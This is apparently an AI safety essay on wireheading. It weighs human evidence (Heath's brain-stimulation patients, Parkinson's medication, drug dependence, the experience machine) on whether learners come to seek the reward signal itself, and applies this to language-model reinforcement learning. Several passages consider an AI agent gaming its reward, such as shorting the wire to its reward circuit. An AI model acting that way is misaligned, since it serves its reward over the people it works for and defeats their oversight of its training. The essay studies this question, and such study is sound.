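Addiction is therefore good evidence that a corrupted teaching signal can change what a learner wants, sometimes so much that it severely neglects the things it wanted before. It is much weaker evidence that learners seek out such a signal in the first place. The mice in the 2022 cocaine experiment had never had the drug when they first pressed the lever, so they can't have pressed it to get cocaine.

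## How far people seek the signal itself

Unlike rats, people who press a button to stimulate their own brains can describe what it feels like. But very few people have had such a button, and most of the early reports come from one psychiatrist, Robert Heath of Tulane University.

### Patients who could stimulate themselves

Heath's group began stimulating patients' brains in 1950. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, puts the total at about 100 patients over three decades, the first of whom had schizophrenia. The doctors usually controlled the current. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, stimulation made some severely depressed patients smile and talk, but the relief ended when the current stopped, so Heath gave a handful of them buttons to press whenever they liked.

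*When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes an experiment that the group published in 1963. A 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures, which the researchers had labelled rewarding or aversive. They gave him a lever and a button and kept changing which electrode each one switched on. They did not report that he had agreed to this or understood its purpose.

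Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) covers two patients and concludes that people will stimulate a site at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of them, B-10, said that current in the septal area felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came. Yet he pressed most often to stimulate a site in the thalamus, which gave him the frustrating sense of being about to recall a memory. An experimenter who could only count presses, as with rats, would have concluded that he enjoyed the thalamic site more.

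The best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy, depression and a history of drug use. He pressed a button for septal stimulation 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. Even 1,500 presses in three hours is about one every seven seconds, far slower than Olds's fastest rats pressed. Still, he protested whenever the researchers took the button away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal.

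Berridge and Kringelbach's *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) questions whether Heath's patient B-19 felt much pleasure. Heath never quoted him as saying that the current felt good, and the stimulation made him want more sex instead of serving as a substitute for it. Berridge and Kringelbach suspect that the electrode caused wanting with little liking. However, Moan and Heath's *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (1972) lists euphoria and relaxation among the effects, and relaxation is hard to interpret as wanting. The lack of a quotation is weak evidence that he felt no pleasure.

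A bigger problem is that almost everything known about B-19's feelings comes from Heath, who was using the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* reports that B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath later paid a prostitute to have sex with B-19, stimulated his brain while they did, and declared the treatment a success. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data. Because B-19 was in custody, he also had reasons to tell Heath what Heath hoped to hear. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Berridge says the current made B-19 very aroused, and the article adds that he found both men and women attractive while it was on. That sounds more like general arousal than a change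 of orientation.

Even if Heath's account is accurate, B-19's pressing could reflect a weak wireheading drive, like that of a rat in an empty cage, because he had little else to do during the sessions.

A later case looks more like a strong drive. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her right thalamus to treat chronic pain. She discovered that the current also produced erotic sensations, which she could heighten by running it continuously at 75% of the maximum, with short bursts at full strength. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. She continued despite episodes of abnormally rapid heartbeat. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain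 implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

In the clinic, the woman said that the erotic sensations often came with an undercurrent of anxiety. She was also extremely thirsty and felt alternately hot and cold, and she never reached orgasm from the brief increases in current. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back soon afterward. She would not have asked for limits if she had wanted the signal regardless of the consequences, so part of her still wanted other things. The case is also weak evidence about dopamine, because her electrode was in a part of the thalamus that relays touch, and nobody reported measuring how much dopamine the stimulation released.

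Doctors in the United States now perform more than 5,500 operations a year to implant electrodes for deep brain stimulation, according to *Emerging neuromodulation treatments for opioid and stimulant use disorders*, but reports of patients who use the device for the feeling are rare. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got from switching his stimulator off and on. The rarity of such reports is weak evidence that people don't seek the signal, because most patients have electrodes in regions that control movement, and doctors set the current. High-frequency stimulation may also work partly by suppressing activity near the electrode, so it may not resemble a burst of dopamine.

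Some patients do have electrodes in or near the nucleus accumbens, and their experiences vary widely. *What's in a "Smile?"* (2004) describes a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who smiled and became euphoric during stimulation there. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported that depressed patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One noticed no change but mentioned that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to go. He went the next day. Another said she would like to take up bowling again. Doctors have even stimulated this region to treat addiction, and *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders* describes the results as promising.

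Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a patient in Tübingen, Germany, who had accumbens stimulation for a psychiatric disorder. His neurologist, Matthis Synofzik, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked how he felt at each. At 4 volts he rated his happiness at 10 out of 10. At 5 volts the feeling was wonderful but a bit too much, and his anxiety rose. They settled on 3 volts. The next day he asked for slightly more, to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the man went home. He had felt close to the maximum and wanted more of it, but he accepted less without a struggle, which is roughly what one would expect if the drive were weak.

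### Dopamine medication in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons. Its main treatment is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Patients typically take levodopa at home several times a day for years, so they can take too much. They provide a better test than the electrode patients because there are many more of them and the drug acts specifically on dopamine.

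Some Parkinson's patients take much more dopamine medication than they need to control their movement symptoms. Doctors call this dopamine dysregulation syndrome, and clinics have typically found it in about 3% to 4% of treated patients. *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* (De la Casa-Fages and Grandas, 2011) describes harm to patients' social, psychological and physical functioning. Deep brain stimulation can relieve the syndrome, worsen it or leave it unchanged, and in some patients the syndrome first appears after the operation.

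Some of these patients take extra doses to prevent the stiffness, slowness and anxiety that can come when a dose wears off, so they may not be seeking dopamine or a good feeling. In 2006 Andrew Evans and colleagues scanned patients with and without the syndrome after a dose of levodopa. Those with the syndrome released more dopamine in the ventral striatum, and the amount was related to how much they wanted the drug but not to how much they liked it.

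Dopamine drugs more often give patients an excessive desire for something other than the drug. A 2010 study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that 13.6% had a problem with gambling, shopping, sex or binge eating. The rate was 17.1% among patients on dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors, and 6.9% among the others. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* cites a year-long study in which such problems eased soon after brain surgery, largely because patients needed less medication.

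So a patient whose medication raises dopamine signalling seems more likely to become fixated on casinos or shops than on the pills. This is expected if dopamine strengthens the pull of whatever a person is doing or thinking about, but it fits poorly with the idea that people generally discover that dopamine itself is what they wanted. The comparison is imperfect because agonists act more slowly than levodopa, and a steady rise may be less attractive than a surge. These patients also have damaged dopamine systems, so healthy people might respond differently.

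### People who try drugs

Far more people have tried addictive drugs than have had electrodes implanted in their brains or taken Parkinson's medication. James Anthony and colleagues (1994) estimated from a national survey that about 16% of Americans aged 15 to 54 had tried cocaine and 1.5% had tried heroin. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a later American survey to estimate how likely users of four drugs were to become dependent at some point in their lives.

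| Drug | Users who had become dependent (1994) | Estimated lifetime chance for users (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 32% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 8.9% |

The 2011 figures include people who had not yet become dependent but probably would. The nicotine figure is also higher because the later survey counted people as smokers only if they had smoked about 100 cigarettes, which excludes those who tried a few and stopped. Even among people who had ever tried a cigarette, a 2018 analysis by Max Birge and colleagues found that 69% went on to smoke daily, at least for a time. For cannabis, Janni Leung and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 13% of users become dependent.

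Most people have never tried heroin, but this is weak evidence about what they would do if they had felt its effects. It shows that the drug's reputation for intense pleasure is not enough to make most people seek it out. Many feared overdose or prison, or never had the chance. In Redish's model, a drug also has no special attraction before the first dose.

People who tried a drug and stopped are more informative, because the drug had already acted on their brains. Roughly four in five people who try cocaine don't become dependent, though most should if contact with a strong dopamine signal were enough to make it a person's main goal. Some of them may have taken too little to feel much, or disliked it. The four in five also include people who never stopped, because the surveys group together everyone who uses a drug without becoming dependent. A woman who drinks two glasses of wine every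 Saturday, for example, counts as a non-dependent user of alcohol. She likes how it makes her feel and arranges her evening accordingly, but she doesn't give up her job for it, so her behaviour suggests a weak drive rather than none.

Dependence shows that a drug can create a desire that persists despite serious harm, but it does not show what the desire is for. Dependence also usually ends. In a companion paper on the same survey, Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that 84% of people dependent on nicotine, 91% of those dependent on alcohol and 99% of those dependent on cocaine would eventually stop meeting the criteria. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because a household survey misses people who have died or are in prison. But they suggest that few dependent users want the drug for the rest of their lives regardless of the harm.

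The differences between drugs also suggest that pleasure is a poor guide to dependence. Few people would say that a cigarette feels better than cocaine, yet smokers are much more likely than cocaine users to become dependent. One reason may be that smokers dose themselves so often. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day, at ten puffs each, gets 73,000 small doses of nicotine a year, and each one could strengthen the habit. Another may be that cigarettes are legal and easy to buy.

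### The experience machine

Drugs harm health and cost money, so a person who cares only about feeling good might still refuse them. In a 1974 thought experiment, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine without these drawbacks. It would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you floated in a tank, believing that everything was really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse it, and took this as evidence that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

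In surveys, most people say they would refuse to connect to the experience machine. Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of participants would refuse, and Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 71% would. Among philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey in 2020, 77% said they would not connect and 13% said they would.

These answers may partly reflect a preference for whatever life one already has. To test this, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked participants to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along and could either stay or return to their real lives. When told only that their real lives were different, 46% chose to stay. That share was 87% among those told they were really prisoners, and 50% among those told they were really rich artists in Monaco.

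If most people cared strongly about living in reality, far fewer should have chosen to stay in the machine when they were told nothing about their real lives. But those who stayed may have had reasons other than pleasure. A man who learns that his wife and children exist only in the machine may stay because he can't bear to leave them. So the reversed story weakens Nozick's argument, but it doesn't show that people care only about how they feel.

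Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Participants split roughly evenly on which life he should choose. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that provided the pleasant experiences, and found that 53% of participants would take the pill, while 29% would connect to the machine. For a pill that improved people's overall functioning, the figure was 89%.

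A person with a strong drive to feel good should accept the machine in every version, including Nozick's. The 71% to 84% who refused therefore seem to lack such a drive, although some may have distrusted the machine. Weijers found that some participants gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the risk of a breakdown. Participants were also predicting how they would make a choice nobody has faced. Those who would accept are choosing a simulated life full of friends and achievements, which is a much better offer than a current that produces a pleasant glow.

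### How strong the human evidence is

People who refuse can still value pleasure. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents generally won't make reward their main goal, but still guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza. Turner accepts that many people value reward weakly and that some value it strongly, though not exclusively. Turner considers this the strongest remaining evidence that trained agents might value reward for its own sake.

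That concession goes further than the pizza choice justifies, because the choice is about pleasure, and Turner doubts that pleasure and prediction error are the same thing. It is hard to see why anyone would want a burst of dopamine they couldn't feel, except as a means to something else. Schlaepfer's patients received electrical stimulation in a main target of the dopamine system and usually couldn't tell that it was on. They reported wanting to visit a cathedral or go bowling.

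The claim that most people don't seek dopamine itself is therefore probably true, but it is a weak claim, because most people in history had never heard of dopamine and so couldn't plan to get it. A stronger claim is that people who know what a powerful pleasure feels like, and can have it again, still wouldn't give up everything else to get it. Reasonably good evidence for this comes from the many drug users who never become dependent and from Parkinson's patients who keep to their prescriptions. Electrode patients add little, because there are so few of them and their doctors controlled so much of what they could do.

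If wanting to feel good counts as a wireheading drive, the man in Tübingen had one, and so do most people who enjoy a drink. A strong drive is rare, and even the woman who wore an ulcer into her finger is only a partial example. She got the electrode for her pain, not for pleasure, and the compulsion developed only after she had felt its other effects.

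## Why most people do not seek the signal

Most people who have heard of heroin never seek it out, and most people who try cocaine don't make getting more of it their main goal. An explanation of why some people never take a drug may not explain why others take it and then stop. Researchers and their critics have proposed at least six explanations, and several could be true at once.

### Credit goes to what comes before the reward

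In the essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an agent that starts with no desires and a little demon that edits its desires. The demon, which stands for credit assignment, compares the reward that arrives with how much the agent wanted what it got. When the two differ, the demon adjusts the agent's desires to close the gap, which stands for the prediction error. But the demon knows nothing about the world, so it may simply make whatever the agent is thinking about more or less desirable.

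Such an agent comes to want the reward signal itself only if it has an idea of the signal and that idea is active when a surprising reward arrives. Byrnes thinks the idea often becomes active too late, because credit goes mainly to what comes just before a reward and people tend to notice a pleasant feeling just after it. By the time the woman in the café thinks "that was good", the smell of the coffee and the weight of the cup have already received the credit.

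The order in which people learn things also matters. A child learns early that eating sweets is rewarding. Years later, a biology teacher explains that sweets set off signals in the brain, which predict the reward just as well. But by then the reward is already expected, so no prediction error remains to give the new idea value. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". The same logic explains blocking, in which a rat that already expects sugar learns little about an added light.

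Brains may also be biased towards crediting simple sights, sounds and tastes over abstract ideas. Byrnes says he is confused about how this would work, but rats do link some cues to some outcomes more easily than others. They easily learn to fear a sound that comes before a shock, or to feel sick at a taste that came before an illness, but they don't easily link a taste with a shock or a sound with an illness.

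In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes someone eating pizza with friends after work. The reward strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought too, which is one way to start acting for the sake of reward. But even someone thinking about reward has to think about where the shop is, so the reward still strengthens thoughts about the world as well.

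Experiments with artificial stimulation show how readily animals assign credit to things they can perceive. In *Stimulation of VTA dopamine inputs to LH upregulates orexin neuronal activity*, mice received a seven-second tone and light paired with laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons, and another cue without the laser. Over training, the paired cue triggered increasing dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review, mentions an experiment in which mice spent more time in the part of a chamber where a laser made their dopamine neurons fire. Stauffer and colleagues found that monkeys came to prefer pictures that led to stimulation. These results show that cues gain value. They leave open whether the signal gains value too, because the animals also got more stimulation by going to that part of the chamber or choosing those pictures.

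Credit may also drift towards the signal, because every particular source of reward sometimes fails. A child with a heavy cold can barely taste sweets, and the disappointment lowers the value of sweets but not of "whatever gives me that nice feeling", because that idea never predicted a reward that didn't come. Over thousands of disappointments, the idea of feeling good should gain value relative to sweets, coffee and parties. Turner allows for something similar in an AI agent that trains on many tasks, because thoughts about reward could gain strength from all of them, while thoughts about mazes gain it only from mazes.

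This drift could explain why most people have a weak wireheading drive. For the drive to be strong, the idea of the signal would have to outweigh everything else that has ever received credit, including food, friends and children. That seems unlikely in someone with an ordinary upbringing, but it isn't ruled out, since a learner whose other wants were tiny would act almost as if it had no other wants.

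### Before the first press

A second explanation is that most people have never felt the signal at full strength, so their brains have had no chance to learn to seek it.

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between working and pressing a lever. Working gives a reward of 1, and the learner's value estimate for it is already 1. Pressing the lever gives a reward of 10, but the learner has never pressed it and values it at 0. Choices don't affect later rewards, so the prediction error is the reward minus the value estimate. The learning rate is 0.5.

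If the learner always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will keep working and never press the lever. Since it never receives the lever's reward of 10, its estimate for the lever stays at 0. The result would be the same if the reward were 1,000.

Now suppose the learner acts at random 10% of the time, choosing evenly between the two actions. It will press the lever on 5% of steps, so the first press takes 20 steps on average. About 36% of such learners still won't have pressed it after 20 steps, but this falls to less than 1% after 100 steps. The first press produces an error of 10, which raises the lever's value to 5. Because 5 is more than 1, the learner presses the lever on 95% of steps from then on, and its estimate rises to 7.5, then 8.75, and eventually nearly 10.

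The same learning rule has produced a lifelong abstainer and something like an addict, although the lever, unlike the drug in Redish's model, delivers the reward the learner comes to expect. The abstainer is not resisting an urge to press the lever, and may understand perfectly well what it does.

But one press isn't always enough to make the lever more attractive than working. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first press raises the lever's value only to 0.5, so the learner goes back to work. It would have to press the lever by chance three times before preferring it.

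In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and the discussion beneath it, Byrnes applies this reasoning to people. Reading about how cocaine works can convince someone that it would feel intense, but Byrnes doubts that understanding alone can make anyone addicted. On this view, what people read and hear changes what they expect but has little effect on the value estimates that drive their choices. This fits the behavior of the mice that Ilango and colleagues studied, which quickly learned to press once pressing had produced a burst of stimulation to their dopamine neurons.

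But hearsay can create a desire. If a friend tells a smoker who has never heard of e-cigarettes that they satisfy the same craving and cost less, the smoker may well want one before trying it. The doughnut in de Font-Reaulx's example lost its appeal because of a printed number. Perhaps words affect desire most when they connect to something the listener already wants, as the description of e-cigarettes does for a smoker, and a description of cocaine has less to connect to.

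This explanation is also weak because it assumes a starting value of 0. If new things attracted the learner enough that it started by valuing the lever at 2, it would press on the first step without random exploration. Many people do try drugs out of curiosity. So the explanation works only if curiosity and reputation leave the estimate low, and it can't explain why so many people try a drug and then stop.

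### Exploration and the theorems about convergence

Some theorems in reinforcement learning seem to predict wireheading. They show that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm eventually finds the policy that collects the most reward. If some action raises the reward signal directly, that policy will usually include it.

Turner illustrates this with a drug on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug is ten steps away and gives a reward of 100 once, working gives a reward of 1 on every step, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. Each update passes some of the drug's value back to the situation one step earlier. After enough updates, the drug is worth about 35 from the learner's home (100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35), while working forever is worth only 10, so the learner sets off to take the drug.

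Theorems of this kind typically require a trial-and-error learner to keep trying every action in every situation. In the lever example, the learner that sometimes acts at random meets this condition, and the abstainer doesn't. No person could meet it, because some actions, such as stepping off a cliff, can be fatal. Turner therefore thinks we can learn nothing from the theorems about whether real agents will wirehead.

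Work on more general environments shows how dangerous full exploration can be. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually learns to act as well as possible in any of the environments it might face. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), such an agent has to enter every trap, meaning a situation it can't escape, because the trap might contain a large reward. It also has to keep exploring for long stretches, since a brief visit could miss a reward that comes late. Once the agent is trapped, it counts as acting optimally because all its actions are equally bad. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) examines three agents that explore in different ways and concludes that exploration gets all of them destroyed or incapacitated.

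A learner that weighs the risks may sensibly stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of ½, another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the discount factor is 0.9. Finding that the second action now gives 1 would add ½ to the reward on every step, a discounted total of 5. A failed attempt loses ½, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 1 in 11. An agent that tries at step 100 and gets nothing estimates that the chance is now too low, and it never tries again. It may miss the better action forever, even though stopping was the best choice given the evidence it had.

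Byrnes calls wireheading an attractor, a state that a system tends to stay in once it gets close. When people try a highly addictive drug, their value estimates change and they want it again. But they decide whether to try it in the first place using the estimates they had before the change, so an agent won't necessarily enter the attractor.

Over a long life, however, even rare random exploration would probably lead the agent there, as the 5% chance per step does in the lever example. An agent that reliably stays away needs a reason to avoid this lever in particular.

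### Foreseeing the change

Someone who can plan ahead may see that taking heroin would change what they want. A father might predict that he would be content on the drug but care less about his daughter. He judges that prediction by what he wants now, which is for her to be looked after. Becoming someone who no longer cares about a goal is usually a bad way to achieve it, and Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead.

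In Byrnes's terms, the drug would bring a high reward, but people act on their value estimate for the thought of taking it, which is low. Some people also reduce the reward itself. A person with a drinking problem may take disulfiram, which makes them ill if they drink, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects. Byrnes describes them as essentially editing their own reward function to match their values.

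Taking these medicines would be odd for someone who wanted only the highest possible reward in the next hour. It makes more sense for someone who wants the most pleasant life overall, because addiction also brings a great deal of misery. People who take them usually have a problem already, so their choice is weak evidence about why others never start.

People also accept many changes to what they want. Byrnes would not mind starting to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would very much mind gradually losing their love for their children. If people refuse because of foresight, we would therefore expect them to do so only when the change threatens something important. They would have no such reason to refuse a pleasure that leaves the rest of their lives intact, which may be why so many people who would never try heroin drink wine.

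The foresight explanation also depends on people already wanting something besides the signal. A learner that cared only about reward could foresee the same changes and welcome them. So foresight can protect existing attachments, but explaining how people acquired them requires something like credit assignment. Foresight also has to come before the first dose. Turner compares keeping a reward button away from an immature AI to keeping cocaine out of a crib until the child can understand the consequences.

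### Rewards that depend on what a person is thinking

In most textbook examples, reward depends on what the learner does and what happens around it. Byrnes thinks some human rewards also depend on the person's own thoughts, especially the rewards behind kindness, guilt and the wish to fit in. In this theory, evolved circuits deep in the brain detect rough clues about thoughts in the rest of the brain and give rewards based on them.

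Someone who likes soft pillows wants to lie on them and doesn't care about pillows locked in a warehouse, but a mother wants her son to be safe even when he is abroad and she will hear nothing from him. If the thought of him being in danger is itself unpleasant, she has a reason to protect him whether or not she will ever learn the outcome.

A reader of Byrnes's post suggested a sharper case. One button makes a rabbit disappear painlessly, and another makes it disappear painfully. After pressing either one, the person takes a pill and forgets everything. Their later feelings will be the same whichever button they press, but most people would surely choose the painless one. Byrnes's theory can explain this, because the thought of the painful button feels bad at the moment of choosing.

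The same reader asked why a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that gave the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes answered that the mathematician would reject a false memory of the proof, and also a pill that merely produced the same good feeling, as cocaine might. But they might happily accept a pill that led them to work out something else important and win real admiration for it. If someone secretly offered them the proof and let them take the credit, some mathematicians would accept, but others would feel no pull towards admiration they hadn't earned.

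These guesses about imaginary mathematicians are the main support the discussion offers. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows how this part of the brain's reward system works. The theory is also hard to refute. When another commenter mentioned a captured revolutionary who dies under torture to keep a secret, Byrnes replied that the revolutionary weighs pain against the wish to be admired and does whatever is more motivating, an explanation that would fit equally well if the revolutionary had revealed it.

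Even if the theory is right, the mechanism it describes protects people mainly from fake versions of social rewards. When a mouse prefers a drop of fat to laser stimulation, a concern for earning the reward honestly is presumably not the reason. A drug that acts directly on dopamine neurons can also bypass whatever circuits check a person's thoughts.

### Brains that evolved to resist

The reader who raised the rabbit case suggested evolution as another explanation. An animal can't learn by trial and error to avoid a mistake that kills it, so the avoidance has to evolve over many generations. Avoidance of wireheading may have evolved the same way, because ancestors who cared about the feeling of having children but not about the children would have left fewer descendants.

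Evolution shapes what animals learn. Rats inherit a tendency to connect illness with tastes but not sounds, and they make this connection even when the illness comes hours after the meal. A fear of heights keeps people away from cliffs even if they have never fallen.

Selection against wireheading may have been weak. Before people could refine drugs or implant electrodes, the best way to get the rewarding feeling of friendship was to have friends, so someone who cared only about the feeling would have behaved much like someone who cared about the friends. Masturbation did let our ancestors get a reward without serving its biological purpose, and evolution has not removed it. Byrnes knows of no case in which evolution changed how the brain learns to stop an animal from gaming its rewards, and suspects that adjusting the rewards themselves was enough.

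A parent who dies to save a child is harder to explain as seeking a feeling. Evolution could have favoured that sacrifice, but a parent who wanted only pleasant feelings would make it only in an odd state of mind.

If evolution did build in resistance, people are poor evidence about other learners. A critic in the discussion under Turner's essay supposed that even if reinforcement learners usually come to care mainly about reward, evolution would still have had an 80% chance of producing people who care about the world. Finding that people do care about the world would then raise the odds against reinforcement learners usually caring mainly about reward by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Turner put the chance nearer 20%, which would allow a factor of up to five. Both figures are guesses, but the difference between them accounts for much of the pair's disagreement about what human behaviour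 shows.

### An argument about cocaine

In the 2025 discussion under Byrnes's post, the reader and Byrnes drew opposite conclusions from not wanting to take cocaine. Their disagreement involves three claims that can't all be true:

- Reinforcement learning makes a learner want whatever would bring the most reward.
- People learn what they want by reinforcement learning.
- Many people know that cocaine would be highly rewarding and don't want it.

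The reader and Byrnes both accepted the claim about cocaine. The reader concluded that human learning must be more than reinforcement learning, while Byrnes concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a learner want the most rewarding thing.

The lever example supports Byrnes's logic. The abstainer in that example learns only by reinforcement, yet never wants the lever. So a reluctance to take cocaine does not by itself show that anything besides reinforcement learning is involved.

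The reader then raised a different problem, using the example of an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button. If the agent isn't very bright, it may enjoy videos of the button just as much. A brighter agent will want someone to press the real button. One that is slightly brighter still may realise that a wire runs from the button to its reward circuit, and want to short the wire instead. So an agent seems to care about the real button only if it has exactly the right amount of intelligence.

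Byrnes replied that the agent's intelligence doesn't determine whether it stops at the button. Videos bring no reward, so an agent that keeps learning will lose interest in them, much as a depressed person stops playing jazz that no longer gives pleasure. Shorting the wire would bring a reward, but the agent can learn this from experience only by doing it. An agent that already loves seeing the button pressed can understand the wire completely and still think that cutting into the wall would ruin the best thing in the world. Doing so would also make the agent stop caring about the button.

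That answers the claim that wireheading is inevitable, but it doesn't show that most learners would come to love the button or plan well enough to protect that preference. The reader is also right that people don't learn everything by reinforcement. Byrnes agrees that nobody learns to vomit by trial and error, and that evolution supplied the innate rewards that start the learning process. So part of the dispute is about how much one can add to a learner and still call it a reinforcement learner.

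### Reward as evidence

The last explanation is that people pursue what de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, and that reward signals are only evidence about it. De Font-Reaulx reaches this view by rejecting two simpler accounts of what reward is.

If reward consists of innate responses to things like food, sex and injury, it can update value estimates. But then science and love are only ways of triggering those responses, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them directly. If reward instead means achieving goals such as raising happy children, it is a more believable aim. But people learn many of those goals, and that learning would already have required an aim.

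If reward is evidence instead, a learner can still learn the right value when individual rewards are wrong. Suppose a sandwich has a basic value of 1 and produces a signal that is sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 1.5. The ordinary temporal-difference rule will still settle at an estimate of about 1, because the errors cancel out. The rule fails when the signal is consistently wrong in the same direction. If healthy eating is what matters, a cake might have a basic value of 0.2 but produce a signal of 1 because it is sweet. The estimate then settles at 1, and eating more cake doesn't correct it.

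A rational agent that knew this could correct for the sugar. It would also have no reason to wirehead, because wireheading would mean deliberately giving itself misleading evidence about its own goal. De Font-Reaulx points out that people see compulsive scrolling through bad news as a problem and can resist it when they stop to think.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs about a drug change how the brain handles value. In *Belief about Nicotine Modulates Subjective Craving and Insula Activity in Deprived Smokers*, researchers told smokers that a cigarette did or did not contain nicotine, regardless of what was in it. During a learning task, activity in the insula, a region that helps to sense the state of the body, followed a market's value only when the smokers had been told there was nicotine. The nicotine itself made no detectable difference, though the sample was small. But the belief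 in nicotine strengthened the brain's response, which is not what one would expect if people discounted signals they knew came from a drug.

Knowing about an illusion often doesn't make it go away. Two lines of equal length can look unequal even after someone has measured them, and someone with an addiction can know exactly what heroin does and still crave it. This comparison suggests that knowledge does more to protect a person's judgement than to prevent their cravings.

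The idea of basic value also needs more explanation. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in motivating a person and says it need not correspond to anything real. Someone might pursue holiness even if nothing is holy. But if nothing outside the mind determines what basic value is, it is hard to say why a drug's signal is misleading and a sandwich's is not. De Font-Reaulx treats the question of what would make value estimates accurate as a separate one. Without an answer, the theory describes how a sensible person might refuse the signal but gives no independent way to tell whether they should.

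### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly about two people. One fully understands the signal but has never tried it. The other has tried it once.

| Explanation | Understands it, never tried it | Has tried it once |
|---|---|---|
| Credit goes to what comes before the reward | Feels little pull towards the signal, and keeps wanting familiar things | Feels drawn to whatever came before it, such as the room, the pipe or the friend |
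| Lack of experience | Feels little pull, however good their understanding | Wants it again if the reward was large enough |
| Foresight | Refuses, and more firmly the better they understand it | Refuses again, unless the first dose has already changed what they want |
| Rewards that depend on thoughts | Refuses if the idea seems fake or shameful | Finds fake admiration hollow, but has little protection from a drug |
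| Evolved resistance | Resists temptations that existed long ago, with less protection from new ones | Resists again if the brain limits the signal's effect on learning |
| Reward as evidence | Sees no reason to seek it | Discounts the experience, though a craving may remain |

Most evidence about people who have never tried the signal comes from hypothetical choices. A slight majority of participants accepted Hindriks and Douven's pill, which counts somewhat against the idea that people feel no pull towards a pleasure they haven't tried. The result fits better with the idea that people foresee harm to what they care about, because a harmless pill threatens less of that than heroin does. But participants could imagine the experiences the pill offered in familiar terms, which may be much harder to do with the effects of a drug.

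Real drug users give better evidence about what happens after the first try. In the lever example, a single press makes the learner return almost every time. Most people who try cocaine never become dependent, so either one dose usually raises its value by much less or other things keep them from returning. The mice that still chose fat after many bursts of laser stimulation show that an animal can pass up the signal without worrying about who it will become. Fat, an ordinary reward, was apparently worth more to them.

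Cocaine users in Fischman's laboratory worked for a dose too small to feel. Their behaviour fits the credit assignment explanation best, because they didn't know about the signal and so could not disapprove of it, foresee what it would do to them or discount it as evidence.

Credit assignment and lack of experience are therefore probably the main reasons people don't seek the signal, and foresight explains many of the deliberate refusals. People who try it and stop seem to do so mainly because they already want other things more, and foresight works for the same reason.

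## What carries over from brains to trained AI policies

Credit assignment and lack of experience probably explain most of why people don't seek the dopamine signal. These explanations apply to an AI policy only to the extent that its training resembles learning in the brain. Language models, the most widely used AI systems, first learn to predict human text in pretraining and only afterwards learn from rewards, through reinforcement learning.

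### Matching the parts

According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, builds a model of the world and plans actions. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Both subsystems evolved within one brain, whereas a separate grader supplies an AI policy's rewards.

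| Job | In the brain | In language-model training | Where the match is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores what happened | Innate reward circuits | Grader | The circuits respond all day to food, pain, faces and much else, while a grader often gives one score per answer |
| Scales the update | Dopamine prediction error | Advantage | Some dopamine signals seem to carry more than value |
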